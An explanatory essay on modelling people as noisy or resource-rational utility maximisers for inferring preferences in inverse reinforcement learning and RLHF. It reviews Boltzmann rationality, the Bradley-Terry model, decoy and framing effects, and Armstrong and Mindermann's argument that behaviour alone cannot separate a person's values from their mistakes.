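# Modelling people as noisy or resource-rational utility maximisers, and where the models fail

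## What does it mean to treat a person as a noisy utility maximiser?

A noisy utility maximiser is a simplified model of a person. The modelled person assigns a number to every option, higher for options they like more, and usually picks the option with the highest number. Economists and mathematical psychologists developed the idea to analyse ordinary choices, such as which goods to buy or which way to drive to work. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to work out what people want, so that a machine can pursue it.

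Researchers try to infer what people want from their behaviour because most goals are hard to write down. A chess program can train against an obvious score, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but nobody has a comparable score for scrambling an egg. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published attempt to learn a score from behaviour. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the quality of the recommended routes rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

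A trip record contains only the turns a driver took. A driver who took the longer road may like the view, dislike the hill on the shorter road, or have missed the exit. To infer the driver's goal from the turns, a system needs a human model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's goals produce their choices.

### Preferences as numbers

A preference is a comparison. Someone prefers tea to coffee, prefers coffee to tea, or is indifferent between them. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options.

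A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers has both properties. Completeness means that, of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent, just as one of any two numbers is larger or they are equal. Transitivity means that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. If she instead preferred water to tea, no assignment of numbers would fit, because water's number would have to be both below and above tea's.

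A representation theorem reverses this reasoning by showing that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, then a utility function that matches them exists. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity are enough. The best-known theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, also covers gambles and needs two more axioms, continuity and independence. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never reverses the preference between them. Someone who obeys all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising her average, or expected, utility. The theorem doesn't require her to calculate or feel utility, and the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

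We can use data to test whether real choices fit some utility function. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) sets out the standard test, Afriat's theorem, for a buyer with a fixed budget who faces changing prices. Suppose she buys basket A on Monday although B is cheaper, and buys B on Tuesday although A is cheaper. She has ranked each above the other, so no utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain both days. If her choices contain no such cycle among any number of baskets, some utility function fits them. Many others fit equally well, because any rescaling of utility that keeps the baskets in the same order predicts the same choices.

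People contradict themselves in this way, and they may choose differently from the same menu on different days. A strict utility maximiser would never do that unless options were tied. Modellers usually account for this by keeping the utility function and making the choice partly random.

### The Boltzmann formula

In machine learning the usual form of randomness is Boltzmann rationality, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical physics. The probability of choosing an option c is

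P(c) = exp(β × U(c)) / Σ exp(β × U(c′)),

where U is the utility function and the sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ on the menu. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity she becomes a perfect maximiser.

When two options differ in utility by 1, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. If the difference grows to 2 while β stays at 1, the person picks the better option 88% of the time. The model therefore predicts that people make mistakes less often when those mistakes lose more utility. With three options worth 2, 1 and 0, and β = 1, the probabilities of choosing them are 67%, 24% and 9%.

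These probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utilities, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves them unchanged. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) concludes that any claim about the right value of β is meaningless until the scale of the rewards is fixed. A fixed β also can't represent a person who improves with experience without some further assumption. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, the formula describes an inability to optimise, not learning.

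### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the utility of a whole drive is the sum of the rewards along the way. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Later methods replaced the assumption of optimality with the Boltzmann formula. They treat the driver's actual route as one option among all the routes she could have taken, and search for rewards that make it probable.

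*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general recipe for inferring a person's reward from their behaviour, even when they never saw a list of options. The designer decides which options the person was implicitly choosing among, translates each into something the robot could do, and applies the Boltzmann formula. Pressing a robot's off switch, for example, counts as choosing that the robot stop rather than carry on. The recipe also covers spoken instructions, physical nudges and even the state of a room, since shoes are in a neat row by the door because somebody put them there. Jeon, Milli and Dragan concede that a designer who guesses the wrong set of options may infer the wrong reward.

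Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with human comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. People could also answer that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. The researchers fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the system to score well on it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied this method to text. Their reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score, and they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to produce high-scoring responses.

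The human model inside RLHF is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. The probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The Bradley-Terry model is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options, with β absorbed into the scale of the scores. Christiano and colleagues note its similarity to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. If people prefer A to B in 73 out of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting score for A is about 1 higher than the score for B. The answers determine only the differences between scores, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and set it so that their labellers' demonstrations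 scored 0 on average. Bradley-Terry is still in everyday use. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as the simple, common choice for pairwise comparisons, and *PrefO2O* (2026) applies it to comparisons between stretches of behaviour.

### Why this formula and not another

The oldest argument for the Boltzmann formula comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. His 1959 choice axiom requires that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. If a diner picks fish twice as often as steak, she still does so when soup is added. The robotics paper *LESS is More* (2020) explains how to get from the axiom to the formula. By the axiom, each option has a weight, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight. If the weight is an exponential function of the reward, the result is the Boltzmann formula.

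Pitis shows how an exponential choice rule can arise if the odds between two options depend only on the gap between their utilities and the better option is always likelier. For three options, the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C must equal the odds of A against C. The utility gaps add, so the function from gaps to odds must turn addition into multiplication, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. The proof needs the third option. With only two, other curves that rise with the gap also satisfy Luce's axiom, so his argument gives no special support to the exponential in pairwise comparison, which is where RLHF relies on it. Pitis offers the axioms as rules for designing artificial agents and does not claim that people obey them.

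People probably don't follow the formula in one well-known case. Pitis imagines a choice among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases a combined 91% of the probability and the one distinct answer 9%. A person who saw the answers as two ideas would presumably split her choices more evenly.

Daniel McFadden's random utility model, published in the 1970s, gives another derivation of the formula. On each occasion, an option's utility is a stable part plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form. Pitis cites John Yellott's 1977 result that, with three or more options and independent, identically distributed noise, Luce's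 axiom holds only if the noise is Gumbel.

The meaning of the random part is less settled. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, it is something the person knows and the observer does not. The driver who turns off the fast road has seen that she is low on fuel, so she has made no mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same mathematics as a perturbed perception of utility, which makes her turn an error. Both readings give the same choice probabilities, but a helpful machine should defer to the driver under the first and perhaps warn her under the second.

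The remaining standard argument appeals to maximum entropy, the principle that a modeller should choose the most spread-out distribution compatible with what she knows. Jeon and colleagues suppose that she knows just one thing about a person, namely how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average. The most spread-out distribution with that average is the Boltzmann distribution, and the size of the shortfall fixes β. For two options worth 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1, and a shortfall of 0.05 to β = 3. Jeon and colleagues conclude that Boltzmann rationality is equivalent to satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. That claims too much. Simon's satisficer takes an option above some threshold, whereas the derivation constrains only an average and allows the occasional terrible choice. It is an argument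 about what to assume in ignorance, and it contains no evidence about how people decide. (Others derive the same formula from a cost of thinking, which is closer to a psychological explanation.)

These arguments alone would not have made the model so popular; it is also convenient. It represents human fallibility with a single parameter, β. For comparisons, the probability of each choice is a smooth function of the scores, which suits the gradient methods used to train neural networks. For demonstrations, the sum over all possible routes is often too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. A system using the model can also recover from a person's mistakes. Suppose a woman prefers tea but once takes coffee by accident, and the system is trying to infer whether she values tea above coffee by 1 or coffee above tea by 1. If it assumes perfect maximisation, the probability of the true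 hypothesis falls to zero, and no later cup of tea can raise it. With β = 3, the accident shifts the odds towards coffee by a factor of about 20, and her next cup of tea reverses the shift.

### Two different ways to be wrong

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) usefully join two criticisms of this model in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They also reject a wider set of views, which they call preferentist. These views hold that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists in maximising the satisfaction of preferences, and that an AI system should therefore satisfy the preferences of one person or of many. The researchers instead want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social role, such as the role of an assistant, and want the people affected to negotiate those standards. Because the paper covers so much ground, they present it as a critical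 review and a research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument for any one thesis.

The first criticism concerns the link between utility and choice. A shopper may want the cheapest phone contract but reliably choose a more expensive one because the monthly price is in large type and the fees are in small type. She has a utility function, but the random-error model misdescribes how she acts on it. The second criticism concerns the utility function itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, which they call a preferential gap. Her preferences are then incomplete, and no single utility function represents them exactly.

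The two failures can produce the same data. Suppose someone repeatedly faces the same pair of job offers and picks each half of the time. For any β above zero, the best-fitting Boltzmann model gives the two jobs equal utility. This is correct if she is indifferent. It is wrong if she has a firm favourite but the contracts confuse her so badly that she chooses at random, in which case a better account of her confusion might recover the favourite. If she cannot rank the jobs at all, the model still gives them equal utility, but there is no favourite to recover.

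## Which human choices can random error not explain?

A noisy utility maximiser can make any single choice, even taking the worse of two jobs, so only patterns across many choices can count against the model. If a person's utilities stay fixed and her errors follow the Boltzmann formula, her choices follow four rules. The odds of her choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. If she usually chooses A over B and B over C, she doesn't usually choose C over A. And she is always more likely to choose the better of two options, however they are described. Experimenters have reported violations of all these rules, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

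### The red bus and the blue bus

The rule about odds is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and Luce started from it as an axiom. The Boltzmann formula obeys it because the odds of option i against option j are exp(β × (U(i) − U(j))), which doesn't depend on any third option.

The standard counterexample goes back to the economist Gerard Debreu in 1960, and *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) works through it. A commuter takes her car half the time and a blue bus the other half. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical except for its colour, which doesn't matter to her. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay at one to one. The odds between the two buses are also one to one, so the formula gives each of the three options a third. But we would expect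 her to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

The model also errs when an option is removed, which could mislead a transport planner. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes a traveller who drives half the time and takes a red bus and a blue bus a quarter of the time each. If the blue bus is withdrawn, the model predicts that she will drive two-thirds of the time, even though she could take the red bus, which is nearly empty and leaves at the same time as the blue one did.

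Written answers can be duplicates too. Pitis imagines ten paraphrases of one answer, and cites *RLHF and IIA* (2023) as a warning that a Bradley-Terry reward model can misrank responses when the candidates include many near-duplicates of one kind of answer.

Economists have had a repair since the 1970s. McFadden's nested logit model sorts similar options into nests, so that the commuter in effect chooses between car and bus, and then between buses. Within the bus nest she follows the Boltzmann formula with parameter β. The nest as a whole has the value (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × U), where the sum runs over the buses, and it competes with the car under a separate parameter μ, which is no larger than β. If the car and both buses have utility 0, the buses' combined share is

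2^(μ/β) / (1 + 2^(μ/β)).

When μ equals β, this gives the old answer of 67%. When μ is half of β, it gives 59%, and as μ/β shrinks towards zero it approaches the 50% we wanted.

The probit model reaches the same result by replacing the Gumbel noise with normally distributed noise, which can be correlated across options. If whatever puts the commuter off the blue bus this morning also puts her off the red one, the two buses' utilities rise and fall together, and the buses split the share that one bus would get alone.

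Both repairs work, but the modeller must know or estimate which options are similar. Similarity is easy to judge for buses but harder for a thousand chatbot answers. Standard RLHF data help little because labellers usually compare two options, and IIA violations only show up when somebody chooses from three or more.

### A decoy that nobody wants

Regularity is the rule that adding an option never raises another option's share of choices. It is a weaker condition than IIA. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* explains that every violation of regularity also violates IIA, but not vice versa. The choices in the bus example, for instance, violate IIA but not regularity.

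Every random utility model obeys regularity as long as the menu doesn't change the utilities themselves. Regularity means that adding an option to a menu can't make an existing option more likely to be chosen. It holds because, on any given occasion, the option with the highest total of utility and noise on a long menu also has the highest total on any shorter menu that contains it. This is true for any kind of noise, including the correlated noise in nested models. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted.

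Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) refuted it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They asked 153 business students to choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets, and described each option with two numbers. One beer, the target, cost $1.80 a six-pack and had a quality rating of 50. Another, the competitor, cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A third, the decoy, cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. Nobody should want the decoy, because the target is better and costs the same. The competitor is also better than the decoy but costs more, so only the target beats the decoy outright.

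Adding a decoy raised the target's share by about 9 percentage points on average, and increased it in 18 of 24 comparisons. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. Only about 2% of choices went to the decoys. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the targets' share fell only from 56% to 53%, perhaps because many students repeated their earlier answers.

Huber and colleagues also point out that a single utility scale has trouble with a decoy even if we ignore how adding the decoy changes choice shares. If nobody ever picks the decoy over the target, the decoy's utility must be infinitely far below the target's. But some people would pick the decoy over the competitor, and some would pick the competitor over the target, so both of those gaps must be finite and can't add up to an infinite one.

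Hidden reasons, like that of the driver who was low on fuel, also don't explain why matched groups of buyers choose differently when one group sees an extra beer that almost nobody picks. Such reasons can explain differences between two buyers, but matched groups should have the same mix of them.

Huber and colleagues suggest several explanations that do involve the menu. A beer rated 40 may make the gap between 50 and 70 look smaller. Or the choice between target and decoy may be so easy that someone who wants to save effort settles it and stops there. (Resource-rational models develop the idea of saving effort.)

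Itamar Simonson's *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989) described a related pattern, the compromise effect. When the added option is extreme but not inferior, the option that is now in the middle is chosen more often. In a later experiment by Simonson and the psychologist Amos Tversky, people choosing between a $170 camera and a $240 camera split evenly. When a $470 camera was added, 57% chose the $240 one and only 22% the cheapest. Simonson's 1989 explanation was that people look for reasons for their choices, and "it's the middle one" or "it beats that one" is an easy reason to give. He supported this with evidence that the attraction effect, the decoy's pull towards the target, was stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others.

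### How solid is the attraction effect?

Most demonstrations of the attraction effect, like the beer experiment, present the options in a small table of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, suspected that the effect depended on the numbers and ran 38 studies to test this. In one of them, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and the decoy was a 23% chance of $507. When the researchers wrote the chances as percentages, the decoy doubled the share of people who chose the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they drew the chances as shaded areas on a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%.

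Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of five purely numerical studies and in none of the 27 in which people could see, taste or touch at least one attribute. When diluted grape Kool-Aid was also an option, the share choosing ordinary grape Kool-Aid fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an earlier experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which 36% of people preferred a nice pen to $6, and 46% preferred it when a plain pen was also on offer. But Frederick and colleagues tried to replicate two of Simonson and Tversky's results with less stylised products and failed both times.

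Defenders of the effect replied that many of these tests couldn't have detected it. *Context effects in consumer decision-making* (Lang, 2026), a review of the dispute, reports their two main complaints, which are that people couldn't always notice that the target beat the decoy, and that some decoys were repulsive, such as Frederick's mouldy orange. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, adds that a decoy should matter little when something else, such as a strong taste for cherry, drives the choice. Lang also objects that Frederick and colleagues' participants didn't have to pay for what they chose. In one experiment Lang cites, the attraction effect grew when choices had real economic consequences. The compromise effect shrank in two comparable studies, and a third found no clear difference.

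The complaint about mouldy fruit is fair, but it doesn't explain the results with the wheels. Participants in a follow-up estimated the chances on the wheels quite accurately, and few people chose the decoy, so people could evidently see it was inferior.

Later evidence supports a weaker claim than the one in the textbooks. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, used methods peer-reviewed in advance to test 2,293 people on six consumer goods in 24 display conditions. They found a robust attraction effect, whose strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. But they measured the target's share among people who chose either the target or the competitor, which tests IIA well but regularity poorly. For example, if two products start with 50% each and adding a decoy leaves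 the target with 48%, the competitor with 42% and the decoy with 10%, the target's share by this measure rises to 53% even though its share of all choices falls.

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that attraction and compromise effects reliably shift relative shares but only weakly raise absolute shares. An older meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found IIA violations throughout, but regularity violations only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand.

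The effect also varies widely between people. In an experiment with 38 people in *Attraction to similar options*, the target won 52% of the time on average, but individuals ranged from 38% to 68%. The effect may also weaken with experience. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* reports a bias towards dominating wines in British purchase data, but a much weaker one among people who bought wine often. Purchase data are harder to interpret than experiments, though, because any sensible buyer prefers a wine that is both better and cheaper.

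People violate IIA, and in some settings they also violate regularity, usually by a small amount. A flexible random utility model can still fit the example with 48, 42 and 10 per cent, but only by assuming that the decoy takes its buyers mainly from the product it resembles less. Nests were invented to capture the opposite pattern.

### Preferences that run in a circle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky claimed to have found people who violate transitivity in a predictable way. He used five gambles, the first offering a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each of the others offered 25 cents less than the one before but a 1/24 higher chance of winning, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He showed the probabilities as sectors of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He expected people to ignore these small differences and take the bigger prize, but to choose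 the safer gamble when they compared the first with the last. He screened 18 students, kept the eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and had them choose between every pair 20 times. Most of the eight showed the intransitive pattern he had predicted.

His criterion was weak stochastic transitivity. If a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she should pick A over C at least half the time. The Boltzmann model always satisfies it.

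Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a person can fail this test without ever having an intransitive preference. Imagine someone whose ranking changes with her mood. A third of the time she ranks A above B above C, a third of the time B above C above A, and a third of the time C above A above B. Each ranking is transitive. Yet she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. The three researchers therefore propose a test that allows any mixture of transitive rankings. For every three options it requires

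P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The moody person just passes the test, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. The researchers reanalysed the data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and concluded that many supposed demonstrations of intransitivity were compatible with transitive preferences.

This is a good reason not to say that psychologists have shown human preferences to be intransitive. However, the test is so lenient that someone who tossed a coin for every choice would pass it. The Boltzmann model with one fixed utility function still can't produce the moody person's choices at any value of β, because her majority choices form a cycle. The reanalysis keeps preferences transitive by giving her several rankings, so a system meant to help her has to decide which one to follow.

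### Errors with a direction

Random errors have no consistent direction. When there are two options, the Boltzmann formula makes people more likely to choose the better one at any β above zero, so it can't explain why most people would choose the worse one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base much of their case against noisy rationality on errors that consistently go in one direction, including framing effects, loss aversion and the misjudging of high and low probabilities.

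Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the most famous example of framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants read that a disease threatened 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would, and only 22% took the certain option. The outcomes are the same in both versions, so any utility function defined over outcomes assigns the options the same utilities in both and predicts the same majority choice.

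Kahneman and Tversky had already proposed an explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. In prospect theory people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as what they have now, and they distort probabilities. In their 1992 revision of the theory, a change of size x has the value

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent 0.88 makes each extra dollar count a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 is loss aversion: losing $100 hurts 2.25 times as much as gaining $100 pleases. A probability p gets the decision weight

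w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 1% chance has the weight 0.055 and a 99% chance has the weight 0.91, which would help to explain the appeal of both lottery tickets and certainty. The value of a gamble with a single prize is w(p) × v(x). With several prizes, the 1992 version applies w to the chance of doing at least as well as each gain, or at least as badly as each loss, and takes differences. (The parameter values are medians from only 25 graduate students, so nobody should treat them as constants of nature.)

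We can apply these formulas to the disease problem by treating lives as if they were dollars. In the version about saving people, the certain option is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and the gamble is worth about 94. In the version about deaths, the certain option is worth about −439 and the gamble about −353. The formulas therefore favour the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, which matches the majority choice in each version.

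Ordinary utility, in which each extra dollar is worth less than the last, can explain why people turn down some fair bets, but it can't account for loss aversion when the stakes are small. Matthew Rabin showed why in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000). Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich she is. If she maximises expected utility of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, which hardly anyone would do.

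The 1979 findings have held up better than the attraction effect. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated the original questions with about 4,000 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though some effects were smaller.

Nested logit and probit can't explain a framing effect. They change how choices are divided among similar options, whereas "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same option. A modeller can instead replace U in the Boltzmann formula with prospect theory's values and use β to account for the remaining random variation. This predicts choices much better, but the result is dangerous to use as a goal, because a system that maximised it could raise the value by rewording the options, without saving anybody. How people are asked also matters, since they sometimes choose one of two bets but put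 a higher price on the other.

### Better predictions, and of what?

Researchers have recently tried to predict choices with far more data and fewer assumptions. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on nearly 10,000 problems, each offering two gambles. They trained neural networks to find the best-fitting theory, loosening the constraints on the theory step by step. Networks restricted to the form of prospect theory could learn any shape for v and w, and they recovered much of what psychologists had found by hand. Networks that allowed one gamble's value to depend on the other gamble predicted choices even better. The final model mixes two utility functions with two probability weighting functions, in proportions that vary with the problem.

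That result is a problem for anyone who hopes more data will reveal the true utility function. With enough data to choose between theories, the researchers predicted choices best when they dropped the assumption that each gamble has a value of its own.

Centaur goes further and has no explicit utility function. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside the training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also predicted choices well when cover stories were altered and in some tasks unlike those in its training data.

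Centaur's critics accept much of its predictive success but question what it means. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people manage about seven. Namazova and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran the model through experiments without giving it a real participant's earlier choices, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with misleading ones. In some tasks Centaur still predicted the original participants' answers better than specialised models did, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the data that have little to do with understanding the task.

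Suppose Centaur had none of these faults and predicted perfectly that 72% of people will choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. A health official who wants to do what those people value would still have to decide which answer to act on.

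## Can behaviour alone separate a person's mistakes from their values?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that the health official's difficulty is general. Even an account of what a person would do in every situation is compatible with every possible goal, unless we assume something about how they make mistakes.

### Splitting behaviour in two

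Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two parts. Her reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her skill, ignorance and bias. Her policy π is what she does in every situation, so

p(R) = π.

A planner, p, is a model of how a person turns a reward function, R, into behaviour, and the Boltzmann formula is one example. The observer knows the person's policy, π, perfectly and has to work out p and R.

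Theorem 1 of "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into π. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity differs from the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, which affects perfect planners too. Suppose we pay a driver a bonus for entering each town and take it back when she leaves, adjusting for any discounting of later rewards. Her best route doesn't change, so we can't tell from her driving whether the bonuses exist. But Rawat and Rust report that we can recover her rewards up to a constant by watching her in two environments where the same actions have sufficiently different effects. More environments don't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because π already describes a person's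 behaviour in all of them.

A machine that picks the wrong reward could do a lot of damage. Its regret is the reward it loses by not following the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which shows that whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. A policy's value under a reward R is the negative of its value under the opposite reward, −R, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R. At least one of those regrets must therefore be half the gap or more. For example, if the machine makes a single choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth −1, the gap is 2. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 whichever action is the good one, while picking an action outright risks a regret of 2. The result describes the worst case but doesn't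 show how likely it is.

### Three bad explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour are absurd, so preferring simple explanations may not exclude absurd planners like the one in the proof.

Suppose a woman faces two situations. When a car is coming, she can wait at the kerb or step out, and she waits. When a friend offers her a cigarette, she can accept or refuse, and she accepts. In fact she wants to stay alive and to give up smoking. The table gives this reasonable explanation of her behaviour and three degenerate ones, with the reward each assigns to her actions.

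| Explanation | Planner | Wait | Step out | Accept | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Works at kerbs, fails with cigarettes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Indifferent | Does the same whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All four predict exactly what she does. But a machine that maximised the greedy reward would hand her cigarettes, and one that maximised the anti-greedy reward would take them away and push her into the road. A machine given the indifferent planner's zero reward would have no reason to do anything.

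### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. In the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability before we look at any evidence.

Any explanation that fits the policy becomes a program for it once we add a short instruction to run the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate explanation adds only a few lines to that program. The greedy one needs a line that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and a line that picks the action with the highest reward. All three degenerate explanations are therefore close to the shortest possible.

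The reasonable explanation and its opposite are also almost equally simple. If we negate the reward and have the planner negate it again, the behaviour stays the same. Under the opposite explanation, the woman wants both to step in front of cars and to smoke, but succeeds only in smoking.

Ruling out these particular explanations wouldn't be enough, because we could still treat her as indifferent at kerbs and greedy with cigarettes. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help either. The greedy planner is slow if it runs the whole policy once for each action it considers, but a few extra lines of code let it recognise the trick and run the policy only once.

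The choice of programming language is a possible weak point. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the reasonable explanation and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming that a few operations, such as running a planner or adding the two minus signs, add at most c bits to an explanation's length, where c is small. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Still, the objection isn't very strong, because the designer of such a language would already have to know the reasonable explanation.

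The size of c matters more. An explanation that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable, so an explanation can be nearly as simple as another and still be much less likely. To show that Occam's razor favours the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable explanation to be much longer than the shortest one. They call this a conjecture and defend it mostly with qualitative arguments.

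One argument is that human mistakes are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of each such mistake. Another is that people disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so any particular verdict about what is rational contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Finally, people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for separating goals from mistakes.

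I don't think these arguments settle it.

Any program for the policy must already reproduce the effect of those digits, for chocolate and for wine. We can also learn more from an explanation than from the policy, even if the explanation doesn't need a longer program. If the brain produces behaviour by pursuing goals with limited skill, the shortest program for the behaviour might do the same, and Occam's razor would favour the reasonable explanation. Physics is also unfinished, and few people take that as evidence against using Occam's razor there.

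On the other hand, the brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward function, in which case the shortest program wouldn't divide behaviour into goals and mistakes. Even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest, it would be shorter than its opposite by only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that favouring simplicity does little to rule out bad explanations, but not that it always selects one.

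### Looking inside the head

Knowing how a person reaches her decisions might help separate her mistakes from her values. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice holds a full house at poker, and Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular tens. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and has worked out that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and his confident play has convinced her that he has them. The two rewards are exact opposites. We could use her reasoning to work out which is right, but only if we already knew which part of it was about the odds and which part was about Bob's manner.

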